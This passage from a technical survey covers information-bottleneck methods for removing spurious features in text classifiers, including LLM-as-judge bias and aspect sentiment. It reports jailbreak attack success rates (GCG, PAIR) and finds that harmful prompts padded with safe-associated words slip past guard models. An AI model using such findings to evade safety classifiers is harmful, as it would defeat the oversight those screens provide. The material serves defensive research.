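A larger β penalizes every feature more, so a bottleneck with one representation can discard real praise along with an incidental word. Two later methods for text, DisIB and DIBJudge, add a second representation for information the task does not need, and train the two representations to share as little information as possible. DisIB learns how to divide features between them during training, while DIBJudge specifies which spurious features the second one should hold.

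### The case against plain compression

The idea comes from work on images. *Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Pan, Niu and colleagues, 2020) presents a theorem that as β rises in the ordinary loss, the best representation loses information about both the input and the label until it holds none. The paper's goal is instead *maximum compression*, in which the representation keeps all the information about the label and nothing else.

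The theorem can't hold in every case. If the text determines the label, a representation that records only the label minimises the ideal loss for every β between 0 and 1, as the core feature did in the earlier keyword example. Raising β within that range loses no label information, and Pan and colleagues use this same case to define maximum compression. The objection that compression loses label information is stronger when labels are noisy. It also applies to trained VIB heads, because the KL term can penalise more information than a dimension holds, and the head can reduce the penalty by adding noise to a useful dimension.

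Their remedy replaces the charge on I(X;Z) with a second representation. Call the task representation R and the other one N. The loss is

−I(Y;R) − I(X;N,Y) + I(N;R)

The objective has three terms and no β to choose. The first term rewards R for predicting the label. The second rewards N for holding the information needed, along with the label, to reconstruct the input. The third penalises overlap between R and N.

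A short argument explains why this leaves R with the label and nothing more. Suppose that the text determines the label and that every term reaches its best possible value. Then N and Y together determine X, and N and R are independent, so

I(X;R) ≤ I(N,Y;R) = I(N;R) + I(Y;R|N) ≤ 0 + H(Y)

R therefore holds at most H(Y) bits about the text. The first term makes R hold H(Y) bits about the label, so R can't hold any other information about the text.

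This solves the problem of lost information, but it doesn't identify which features are spurious. In the keyword example, if the core feature C always matches the label and the keyword S matches it 90% of the time, the loss is lowest with C in R, and N encodes whether the keyword matches the label. But if S matches 95% of the time and C only 90%, the loss is −2.127 with S alone in R, −1.944 with C alone and −1.658 with both, so R keeps the shortcut and N encodes whether the two features agree. The loss is 0.183 lower with S alone than with C alone, the same gap as under the ordinary bottleneck, because both losses rank the two features by how well they predict the training label.

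Wu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations*, had already split each text into several noisy representations, trained each one to predict the label and penalised dependence between them. VIB alone raised the accuracy of sentiment classifiers trained on Yelp reviews and tested on Amazon reviews from 87.4% to 88.5%, and adding the separation raised it to 89.8%.

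### How DisIB works

*Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Pan and colleagues' loss to help text classifiers resist word substitution, so R stands for robust features and N for non-robust ones.

The classifier branch estimates I(Y;R). An encoder such as BERT turns the text into a vector, the method adds random noise to get r, and a classifier predicts the label from r with the usual cross-entropy loss. In VIB, the head sets the amount of noise for each text, and a KL term penalizes it for adding too little. DisIB has no KL term and fixes the standard deviation of the noise at 30, a value Xu and colleagues chose by experiment.

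The reconstruction branch estimates I(X;N,Y). A second encoder produces n, with noise of standard deviation 5. Another network takes n and the correct label and predicts the average of the text's token embeddings, because words are discrete and can't be reproduced the way an image model reproduces pixels. Its loss is the squared distance from that average. Since the network already has the label, n needs to supply only the information that the label doesn't.

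This target is much weaker than the theory requires. "The critic liked it but the audience did not" and "The audience liked it but the critic did not" contain the same words, so their average word embeddings are identical. N can therefore reconstruct the average perfectly without recording who liked the film. The argument that R holds only the label assumes that N and Y determine the whole text, so it doesn't apply here.

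The third part is a discriminator, a small network that estimates how much n and r have in common. It receives some pairs from the same text and others that the method has made by shuffling, so that n comes from one text and r from another. If D is the probability it assigns to a pair being genuine, and it sees equal numbers of both kinds, then for an ideal discriminator

I(N;R) = E[ ln D/(1 − D) ], averaged over genuine pairs

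A discriminator that cannot distinguish genuine pairs from shuffled ones outputs D = 0.5, which gives an estimate of zero. A genuine pair with D = 0.8 contributes ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the encoders to make genuine and shuffled pairs harder to tell apart. A weak discriminator may miss shared information, and training then does not push the encoders to remove it. At test time only the first encoder and the classifier run.

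### Results under attack

Xu and colleagues count 96 experiments, apparently one for each of six baselines under four attacks on four datasets. The datasets are AG News, SST-2, IMDB and MR, another collection of short passages from film reviews. The researchers attacked 500 texts from IMDB and 1,000 from each of the others. The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy under attack. RSMI is a defence that smooths predictions by randomly masking words.

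| Classifier | SST-2, TextFooler | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, PWWS | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.6 | 18.0 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| RSMI | 14.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 48.1 | 54.6 |
| IB layer | 24.2 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 57.4 | 53.2 |
| IB layer with FreeLB | 23.9 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| DisIB | 29.1 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 71.6 | 46.8 |
| DisIB with FreeLB | 45.7 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 84.6 | 62.6 |

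DisIB beats the IB layer in most of these tests and has similar accuracy on clean text. The clear exception is PWWS on IMDB, where DisIB scores 6.4 points below the IB layer and 7.8 below RSMI. On SST-2 under TextFooler, DisIB leads the IB layer by 4.9 points. The choice of 1,000 texts gives that lead a standard error of about 2 points, and differences between training runs would add to it.

The highest scores come from adding FreeLB, the adversarial training method. On SST-2 it raises DisIB's score by 16.6 points but barely changes the IB layer's. Xu and colleagues did not include FreeLB without a bottleneck, so the table doesn't show how much of the 45.7% depends on DisIB.

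They also tested DisIB on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it is trained to refuse. They replaced the first encoder with the language model itself. On the model Vicuna, the success rate of an automated attack called GCG fell from 100% to 74% with an ordinary bottleneck and 72% with DisIB, so most of the reduction came with the ordinary bottleneck. The success rate of another attack, PAIR, fell from 88% to 84% with the ordinary bottleneck and 78% with DisIB. DisIB left the share of harmless questions that Vicuna answered at 98%, while the ordinary bottleneck lowered it to 94%. On LLaMA-2, both attacks had success rates 4 points lower with DisIB than with the ordinary bottleneck.

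### The same baselines in two papers

The IB layer scores 24.2% on SST-2 under TextFooler in Xu and colleagues' tests, but Zhang and colleagues reported 37.6%. Most of the gap probably comes from Zhang and colleagues' 15% limit on changed words, since their results without the limit are closer to Xu and colleagues' figures.

| Classifier on SST-2, TextFooler | 2022, 15% limit | 2022, no limit | 2025 |
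|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| InfoBERT | 31.5 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| IB layer | 37.6 | 21.1 | 24.2 |

DisIB's 29.1% is 4.9 points higher than the IB layer's result in the 2025 rerun, and this is the only comparison that holds the attack and the test texts fixed. DisIB's result is also 8 points higher than the 21.1% from the unlimited attack, but 8.5 points lower than the IB layer's original 37.6%.

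Attack settings don't explain every discrepancy. On AG News under TextFooler, BERT's score rises from 9.1% in the older paper to 18.0% in the newer one, while InfoBERT's falls from 65.0% to 28.2%. A stronger attack should lower both. InfoBERT's accuracy on clean IMDB reviews also drops from 91.9% to 78.6%, which suggests it trained badly. Xu and colleagues used the released code and recommended settings for each baseline, but settings that work in one setup can fail in another.

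The IB layer failed most clearly with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where it classified only 43.5% of clean AG News texts correctly, compared with 95.4% for DisIB. DisIB's lead under TextFooler, 78.2% to 3.8%, therefore mostly reflects the IB model's failure to learn the task. With RoBERTa, where the IB layer trained properly, the two methods scored 75.5% and 75.9% under TextFooler. DisIB had a larger advantage under DeepWordBug, at 67.3% against 59.6%.

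### What the second branch contributes

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of DisIB and repeated the four attacks, on what appears to be SST-2. Averaged over the attacks, the results were:

| Version | Average accuracy under attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Full DisIB | 37.4 | 29.3 |
| Without the reconstructor | 32.4 | 23.5 |
| Without the discriminator | 32.9 | 24.7 |
| Without the whole second branch | 34.9 | 27.4 |

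Removing the whole second branch hurts performance less than removing either part of it alone. This leaves an encoder, fixed noise and a classifier, with no second representation and no penalty on information. The reduced model scores 27.4% under TextFooler, compared with 24.2% for the IB layer in the main results. It also achieves about nine tenths of DisIB's improvement over ordinary BERT.

The result for the version without the discriminator is also hard to explain. If the two encoders share no parameters, as the method's description implies, only the discriminator connects the branches. Without it, the second branch can't affect the classifier, so this version should perform the same as the one with no second branch, but its average is 2 points lower. That difference is probably chance variation between training runs, and it is nearly as large as the 2.5 points that the full second branch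 adds.

So the ablation gives more support to noise than to separation. Noise during training might produce better features, or it might change the classifier's confidence in ways that interfere with the attack, as Raina and colleagues found for other defences. Xu and colleagues also tested one attack that chooses words by the gradient of the loss instead of by deleting them one at a time. Under this attack on MR, DisIB had 56.8% accuracy and the IB layer had 50.5%, so the advantage does not depend entirely on how an attack ranks words. But they did not repeat the main tests with corrected confidence, or test whether DisIB stops relying on a cue that no longer predicts the label.

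### DIBJudge: naming the spurious features

*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) deals with a known spurious feature. Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. In many languages, such judges favour text that reads like machine translation over human-written text, even when the machine version contains mistakes. The paper calls this *translationese bias*.

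To measure this bias, the researchers paired human-written answers with versions machine-translated into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it chose the same answer both times. *Bias severity* is the share of these consistent choices that favour the machine version. On pairs where both answers are correct, a judge with no preference would score 0.5. On pairs where the researchers added an error to the machine version, a perfect judge would score 0.

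GPT-4o showed more of this bias in languages with little training data. Its choices correlated with how close a language model's internal representation of the answer was to its typical representation of English, and with how predictable the answer was given its English translation. Both are plausible shortcuts for a model trained mostly on English and on translated text, although the correlations don't prove that they cause the bias.

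DIBJudge is a method for fine-tuning a judge so that it relies less on these properties. Its loss keeps the ordinary bottleneck and adds two terms:

−I(Y;R) + β·I(X;R) − γ·I(S;B) + λ·I(R;B)

Here R is the task representation, B is the bias representation and S stands for the spurious properties. B has to predict the two suspected shortcuts, whereas N in DisIB has to reconstruct the rest of the text. The last term discourages R from encoding the shortcuts too.

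Two encoders based on a small embedding model, Qwen3-0.6B, produce R and B. R contains one noisy vector per token, with the same KL penalty as VIB. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, takes these vectors and the instructions as input. The bottleneck therefore sits before the large language model instead of between its last layer and a classifier. B is used only during training, where one task pulls it towards a representation of back-translated text and another trains it to predict which of several bands the text's log-probability falls into.

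DIBJudge penalises the squared covariance between every dimension of R and every dimension of B instead of using a discriminator. If R and B are jointly Gaussian and weakly related, and the dimensions within each are uncorrelated, their mutual information is roughly half the sum of the squared correlations between them. For example, two one-dimensional Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.1 share about 0.005 nats. But covariance can miss nonlinear dependence. If z follows a standard normal distribution, z and z² have zero covariance even though z determines z².

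On Llama-3-8B, this penalty reduced bias severity from 0.284 to 0.142 and increased training time by 18%. The penalty was also compared with three measures that capture more general forms of dependence, two of which need an additional neural network. These reduced bias severity to between 0.138 and 0.145 but more than doubled training time, so the simpler penalty seems to be enough here.

### DIBJudge's results

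The researchers trained DIBJudge on the data behind mR3, an existing multilingual judge, and tested it on three collections of answer pairs. M-RewardBench covers 23 languages through translations of an English benchmark, MM-Eval gives priority to text by native speakers of 18 languages, and RewardBench is in English. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the percentages of pairs judged correctly were:

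| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.12 | 82.20 | 88.81 |
| mR3 | 88.58 | 85.29 | 90.10 |
| DIBJudge | 91.37 | 87.53 | 91.01 |

DIBJudge also uses an additional embedding model, so the gain over mR3 doesn't come only from the loss.

The bias results include a version with an ordinary bottleneck. The table gives average severity on pairs where the machine version contains an error, so lower is better. Belebele is a reading-comprehension dataset, Aya contains open-ended instructions and XL-Sum contains news summaries. High, middle and low refer to how much training data the languages have.

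| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain bottleneck | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, high | 0.074 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Belebele, middle | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| Belebele, low | 0.117 | 0.194 | 0.097 |
| Aya, high | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| Aya, middle | 0.138 | 0.123 | 0.055 |
| Aya, low | 0.266 | 0.216 | 0.164 |
| XL-Sum, high | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| XL-Sum, middle | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
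| XL-Sum, low | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.069 |

Plain compression reduces the bias in eight of the nine groups. In the ninth, the low-resource languages of Belebele, it makes the bias much worse, which fits the concern that a bottleneck may keep a simple spurious feature and discard a useful one. DIBJudge does better than both alternatives in all nine groups. Its relative gains are smallest in the low-resource languages, where the bias is most serious. On Belebele, it removes 84% of the bias for high-resource languages but only 17% for low-resource ones.

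DIBJudge also reduced two biases that the researchers had not labelled. The correlation between an answer's length and its rating was 0.553 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.482 with a plain bottleneck and 0.314 with DIBJudge. The judge's preference for its own answers was 0.314 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.276 with a plain bottleneck and 0.219 with DIBJudge. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the ideal correlation with length may not be zero.

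A linear probe could distinguish human from machine text with 82.4% accuracy using an ordinary fine-tuned model's representation, 96.1% using B and 50.3% using R, where guessing gives 50%. DIBJudge's covariance penalty removes exactly the linear relationships that a linear probe can use, so this test is fairly easy to pass, and a nonlinear probe would be stricter. Unlike VIBERT's probe result, though, this one comes with direct evidence that the judge's choices changed.

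### What the variational term adds

The results for VIBERT and the IB layer did not show whether the gains came from the penalty on information, the noise or the narrower vector. The DIBJudge researchers compared these possibilities directly by replacing the variational bottleneck with three alternatives. A *low-rank projection* passes the representation through fewer dimensions, without noise. *Plain noise* adds random values but does not penalise information. *Vector quantisation* replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned list.

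| Bottleneck | Accuracy on M-RewardBench | Bias severity |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank projection | 88.2 | 0.185 |
| Plain noise | 85.5 | 0.182 |
| Vector quantisation | 84.9 | 0.082 |
| Variational | 89.3 | 0.091 |

The variational version has half the bias severity of either the projection or the noise, and is more accurate than both. Vector quantisation removes slightly more bias, but its accuracy is 4.4 points lower. So neither a narrower vector nor random noise explains the benefit here, whereas in DisIB a branch with fixed noise gave most of it. Testing several noise levels and projection sizes would make the comparison more convincing, since a single badly chosen setting could make either alternative look weak.

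In another ablation, the variational compression term matters less. With only the bias-prediction and separation terms, bias severity was 0.035 and accuracy 89.10%. Adding compression changed these to 0.031 and 89.85%. Compression alone gave 0.124 and 85.25%, while separation alone gave 0.053 and 85.85%. By these figures, separation accounts for most of the reduction in bias, and compression mainly helps accuracy. It's unclear why removing compression has so little effect when replacing it with a projection doubles the bias.

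The value of labelling the shortcuts is equally unsettled. In the same ablation, removing the bias-prediction term raised severity only from 0.031 to 0.039. In a separate ablation, removing both of the tasks that implement this term raised it from 0.147 to 0.421. The full model's severity differs between the two ablations, which suggests that they used different test data, but that alone doesn't explain why labelling the shortcuts matters so much more in the second.

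## Bottlenecks in aspect-based sentiment analysis: CVIB and CEIB

DIBJudge works only if someone can name the spurious features before training. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the main suspected one is easy to name, and researchers have built tests that break its correlation with the label. The classifier receives a sentence and one thing it mentions, called the aspect, and predicts whether the opinion expressed about that aspect is positive, negative or neutral. In "the food was great but the service was slow", the label is positive for "food" and negative for "service".

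The typical shortcut is to use an opinion word that describes another aspect, such as "great" when the question is about the service. This usually works, because people who like one part of a meal tend to like the rest. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, examined the standard test sets, which are restaurant and laptop reviews from the 2014 SemEval competition. In 79.6% of the restaurant items and 83.9% of the laptop items, every aspect in the sentence had the same sentiment. On the 122 restaurant items where the target's sentiment differed from that of every other aspect, the best model's accuracy fell from 86.70% to 63.93%. Outside SemEval, *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that between 50% and 72% of real reviews that cover several aspects express the same sentiment about all of them.

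Xing and colleagues then built ARTS, a larger test set, by editing the original items in three ways. The examples start from "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", where the target is "burgers".

| Edit | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REVTGT | The target's sentiment | "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" |
| REVNON | The other aspects' sentiment | "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" |
| ADDDIFF | New aspects with the opposite sentiment | "Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!" |

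The restaurant set grew from 1,120 to 3,530 items and the laptop set from 638 to 1,877. These totals apparently include the original items, on which the shortcut still works, so plain accuracy on ARTS is a lenient measure. Xing and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, which counts an original item as correct only if the classifier labels it and all its variants correctly. The CVIB and CEIB papers report only accuracy and F1.

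### CVIB: a mask after every layer

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Variational Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, address a different shortcut. In restaurant reviews, the words "never had" often appear with a positive label, and a model that has learned this misclassifies a neutral sentence containing them. Their method, CVIB, trains two networks together. Each combines BERT with a graph network that follows the grammatical links between the aspect and the words around it. The first network is an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy. The second has a bottleneck after each of BERT's 12 layers, and only this one classifies new texts.

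Each bottleneck is a mask that multiplies the layer's output:

output = z ⊙ f(output of the previous layer), with z = μ + σ·ε

Here f is the BERT layer, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication and ε is random noise. CVIB learns one μ and one σ for each of a layer's 768 dimensions and applies them to every word of every review, whereas in a single bottleneck head μ and σ depend on the text. The mask in CVIB can therefore turn a dimension down only for all texts at once.

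The loss for the second network is

β·Σ ln(1 + μ²/σ²) + 12 × cross-entropy

with the sum taken over all dimensions of all layers. A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 costs ln 5, or 1.609. With σ = 1 it costs 0.693, and with μ = 0 it costs nothing. When μ²/σ² reaches zero, the dimension carries no information and the network prunes it. Since every layer pays for what it takes from the layer before, training can remove a cue early instead of waiting for the final representation.

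Chang and colleagues set β to 1 for every layer. Taken literally, their formula and starting values would give an initial penalty of about 166,000, because each of the 9,216 dimensions contributes 18. The loss from guessing among three labels is only 12 × ln 3, or 13.2. The software probably scales one of the terms in a way the formula omits, so this β is not comparable with the values for bottleneck heads.

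The contrastive loss ties the two networks together. Let s(i,j) be the cosine similarity between the ordinary network's representation of review i and the pruned network's representation of review j. For each review i in a training batch, the loss is

−ln [ exp(s(i,i)/0.05) / Σ exp(s(i,j)/0.05) ]

where the sum runs over the other reviews in the batch. Minimising it pulls the two representations of the same review together and pushes representations of different reviews apart. Both networks add this loss to their own with a weight of 0.25.

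CVIB's contrastive loss doesn't use labels, so it pushes apart the representations of two complaints about slow service just as it does those of a complaint and a compliment. This encourages the pruned network to keep details that distinguish individual reviews, including some that the bottleneck is supposed to remove. The loss also pulls the pruned network's representations towards those of the original network, which may have learned the spurious correlation.

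### How much of CVIB's gain comes from the bottleneck

Chang and colleagues tested CVIB on the 2014 restaurant and laptop reviews, restaurant reviews from 2015 and 2016, and MAMS, a collection of sentences that each express different sentiments about different aspects. They compared it with 16 baselines. The most informative is RGAT-BERT, which has the same architecture but no bottleneck or contrastive loss. CVIB was more accurate than RGAT-BERT on all five datasets, by between 1 and just over 3 points.

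The advantage was larger on ARTS, where accuracy rose from 71.64% to 77.48% on restaurants and from 66.30% to 73.21% on laptops. A model that relies less on the shortcut should gain more where the shortcut fails. CVIB did worst on the REVTGT items, with 68.32% on restaurants and 60.09% on laptops, so it often missed a change in the target's own opinion word. Chang and colleagues give no baseline scores for the separate types of edit, so it is hard to tell which types account for the improvement on ARTS.

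They also removed each part of the method in turn. The table shows their results averaged over the five ordinary test sets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare neutral label counts as much as the others.

| Version | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| Contrastive loss only | 84.2 | 76.0 |
| Bottleneck only | 85.3 | 77.7 |
| Both | 86.5 | 79.9 |

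The bottleneck alone accounts for 1.7 points of the 2.8-point accuracy gain, the contrastive loss alone accounts for 0.5, and the remaining 0.6 appears only when the two are combined. The version with only the contrastive loss trains its second network with random dropout instead of the learned mask, so it also serves as a control for noise. The full method beats it by 2.3 points, which is better evidence for a learned penalty than DisIB's ablation, where fixed noise produced most of the gain.

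However, Chang and colleagues did not run the ablation on ARTS. The shortcut usually gives the right answer on the ordinary tests, so these gains could come from less overfitting in general. The baseline for the 2014 restaurant reviews is also uncertain. The version with neither part should be identical to RGAT-BERT, but it scores 84.38%, against 86.60% for RGAT-BERT in the main comparison. CVIB's gain on that dataset is therefore either 1.0 or 3.2 points.

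### What a counterfactual example adds

A penalty on information treats equally predictive features alike, so CVIB cannot identify which of two strong cues is spurious. Counterfactual examples can reveal this. Each is a copy of a training text with a small edit that changes the label and leaves everything else unchanged.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, give an example from Kindle book reviews, where the word "free" tends to occur in negative reviews. One negative review reads "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", and replacing "boring" with "interesting" makes it positive. In this pair, "free" occurs once with each label, while "boring" and "interesting" still predict the label.

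The same step reverses the outcome of the earlier example, in which a keyword matched the label 95% of the time and the core feature 90%. Suppose we add a copy of every review that reverses the recommendation and the label but keeps the keyword. The keyword matches the label in 5% of the copies, and so in 50% of all texts, which reduces its information about the label from 0.714 bits to zero. The core feature still matches 90% of the time and keeps its 0.531 bits. An ideal bottleneck would now drop the keyword at every β and keep the core feature when β is below 0.531.

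This works because the edits add information missing from the original data, namely that the recommendation determines the label and the keyword does not. The edits can come from a person, a dictionary of antonyms or a language model. If they had reversed the keyword and the label together, the same arithmetic would have removed the core feature's correlation with the label.

Wang and Culotta tested a simple word-based classifier on film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment. Adding counterfactuals made with antonyms raised its accuracy on these reviews from 61.5% to 74.4% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews from 81.6% to 74.2%. Adding counterfactuals written by people raised accuracy on the rewritten reviews to 86.9%. They also varied the strength of the standard penalty on large weights. No setting improved accuracy on the rewritten texts by more than 2 points,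 and the strongest penalty lowered it from 51.4% to 40.8% on Kindle reviews. That penalty acts on the classifier's weights instead of I(X;Z), but it also fails to distinguish spurious features from genuine ones.

### CEIB: pairing originals with counterfactuals

Chang, Yang and colleagues, who also developed CVIB, combined the two ideas in *Counterfactual-Enhanced Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (CEIB), presented at AAAI in 2024. They generate the counterfactuals with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model. For each review, they choose a label it does not have, write a prompt containing the aspect and a phrase that expresses the new label, and hide 30% to 80% of the review's words. T5-XXL then fills in the hidden words. Four prompt patterns yield ten candidates per review, and a BERT classifier trained on the original data picks the highest-scoring candidate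 for each new label.

That last step may work against the method's purpose. If the BERT classifier has learned to treat "never had" as positive, it will give a lower score to a negative candidate that contains the phrase. The selection would then favour candidates in which T5-XXL has replaced the phrase, which don't help break the correlation.

During training, CEIB pairs each original review with a counterfactual that has the same aspect and label but comes from a review with a different label. For instance, it might pair a real complaint about service with "I have never had worse service", an edited version of "I have never had better service". With bars marking the counterfactual and like terms collected, the objective to minimise is

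β·I(X;Z) + β·I(X̄;Z̄) − (1 − α)·I(Z;Y) − α·I(Z̄;Y)

The last two terms reward the model for predicting the label from the original and from the counterfactual. Chang and colleagues use values of α from 0.5 to 1, so this ideal objective gives the counterfactuals at least as much weight as the originals.

The trainable version has three parts:

cross-entropy on the original + α·KL(prediction on the original ‖ prediction on the counterfactual) + β·(‖z‖² + ‖z̄‖²)

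The KL term penalises the classifier for making different predictions on the two texts. With two labels, predictions of 90% and 10% on the original and 50% each on the counterfactual would give a divergence of 0.368 nats. A classifier can reduce the divergence by relying on what the two complaints share, which excludes "never had" because it occurs in only one of them.

The third part of CEIB barely acts as a bottleneck. Chang and colleagues set the noise to zero, which reduces the VIB penalty to the squared length of z. Without noise, halving every number in z and doubling the output weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction or removing any information from z. Any gain from CEIB is therefore weak evidence that compression helps.

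CEIB's accuracy averages 86.9% over the same five datasets, compared with 83.9% for BERT-SPC, which fine-tunes BERT on the same input without CEIB's additions. Adding the counterfactuals to ordinary training gives 84.5%. Keeping the new objective but pairing each review with another real review of the same aspect, instead of a counterfactual, gives 85.8%. On these figures, the objective matters more than the generated data. But the ablation removes the KL term and the length penalty together, so it doesn't show the effect of compression alone. Chang and colleagues also did not run the ablation on ARTS, where counterfactuals should help most. Xing and colleagues had already improved performance on ARTS by up to 32.85% by training existing models on similar edits, without a bottleneck.

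Some of CEIB's published figures are also doubtful. Its accuracies for the three labels on the 2015 and 2016 restaurant reviews all match CVIB's to the second decimal. Several ablation scores are identical too, including both scores on MAMS for the versions without a bottleneck. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce so many equal numbers, so some entries were probably copied from one paper to the other by mistake.

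### Later work

The CEIB paper does not compare its method with CVIB. A more recent paper, *GHI* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compares its method with CEIB but not CVIB. GHI groups the words of a sentence by their distance from the aspect, their grammatical links and learned patterns, then combines evidence across the groups. It uses neither a bottleneck nor counterfactual data. The table lists the published ARTS results side by side.

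| Method | Encoder | Restaurants, accuracy | Restaurants, F1 | Laptops, accuracy | Laptops, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGAT-BERT | BERT | 71.64 | 60.10 | 66.30 | 55.68 |
| CVIB | BERT | 77.48 | 71.74 | 73.21 | 70.47 |
| CEIB | BERT | 80.00 | 73.97 | 69.18 | 65.51 |
| No additions | DeBERTa | 74.97 | 66.48 | 67.71 | 65.60 |
| GHI | DeBERTa | 81.08 | 76.27 | 76.13 | 74.12 |

CEIB scores higher than CVIB on restaurants but 4 points lower on laptops, so the counterfactual data brought no consistent improvement. GHI does better than both, but it starts from DeBERTa, a stronger encoder. On the ordinary tests, Du and colleagues found that replacing BERT with DeBERTa raised accuracy by 3.7 points on restaurants and 5.3 on laptops, while GHI's added components raised it by 1.0 and 1.4. But CVIB and CEIB with BERT are more accurate on ARTS than DeBERTa alone, so a better encoder evidently does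 not remove this shortcut by itself.

Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026) focus on the quality of the edits. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* requires each edit to reverse the opinion about one aspect and leave the others unchanged. If "great food and quick service" becomes "awful food and slow service", the opinion about the food still predicts the label for the service, so a classifier can still use the shortcut. Prompting alone preserved the other aspects' sentiment 64.2% of the time, and adding their checks raised this to 91.1%.

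Training on the unchecked edits improved accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, and training on the checked ones improved it to 74.6%. The test pairs seem to come from the same editing procedure, which would favour the checked edits. Rafiuddin and colleagues do not include CEIB in their comparison. CEIB selects counterfactuals based only on the target aspect, so some of them may have reinforced the shortcut they were meant to break.

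## Shortcuts in classifiers that detect harmful prompts

Companies that run chatbots use text classifiers to screen users' prompts and the model's replies. The chatbot may produce dangerous text if the classifier misses a harmful prompt, and it refuses legitimate questions that the classifier wrongly flags.

A *guard model* is a screening classifier, usually a separate language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers add one because a chatbot's own safety training does not cover every risk of every application (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *When Refusal Looks Safe*). A probe, another kind of screening classifier, needs much less computation because its input is the activations that the chatbot computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that check a response while the model is still writing it. They average their scores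 over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot cause a whole text to be flagged. According to Kale and Vishwanath (2026, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*), Anthropic runs probes in many of its products, and putting probes in front of larger classifiers can cut costs more than tenfold.

Both kinds of classifier can learn to react to alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trains probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that share such words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a program, while "How can I kill a person?" is a request for help with murder. The core feature is the user's intent, so a classifier that flags both prompts because of the word "kill" is using a shortcut.

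Most training data contains few pairs like this. Developers often generate examples with a language model, which tends to reuse phrasings. Others combine whole datasets from different sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a collection in which six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Anything that identifies one of these sources, such as an email layout, also predicts the label.

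### Keywords in guard models

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for keyword shortcuts in the training data of WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. They scored the link between each word w and each label y by *local mutual information*:

LMI(w,y) = p(w,y) · log[ p(y|w) / p(y) ]

Summing this over all words and both labels gives the ordinary mutual information between word and label. Suppose half the words in a dataset come from safe prompts. A word that makes up 2% of the text and comes from a safe prompt 90% of the time scores 0.018 × ln 1.8, or 0.0106 nats. A word 200 times rarer that occurs only in safe prompts scores 0.0001 × ln 2, or 0.00007 nats. The measure therefore favours common, fairly reliable cues over rare, perfect ones. In WildGuard's data, the top cues for the safe label were typical of questions, because the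 safe prompts tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands.

To test whether guards use these cues, Tasawong and colleagues made meaningless lists from the 100 words most associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more lists as the number of these words grew, which did not happen with random words. Words associated with the safe label made both guards miss more of 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard missed 135, up from about 40 judging by its normal accuracy, and WildGuard missed 20, up from about 5. WildGuard evidently relies on these words much less than NemoGuard.

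They then compared six guards on six safety datasets. The table shows WildGuard's results and the percentage of words in each dataset's safe prompts that are associated with either label. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags.

| Dataset | Safe-associated words | Harmful-associated words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
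| WildGuard training data | 33.0 | 16.5 | | |
| XSTest | 29.4 | 13.2 | 98.4 | 91.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5 | 27.6 | 92.6 | 85.1 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 99.2 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 23.8 | 57.4 | 91.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3 | 26.3 | 58.2 | 95.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 31.2 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

Precision is highest on XSTest, the only dataset whose safe prompts have a mix of keywords similar to the training data's, and lowest on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts were written to sound harmful. Given the sizes of the two datasets, these figures imply that WildGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe prompts in XSTest and about 77% of those in OR-Bench.

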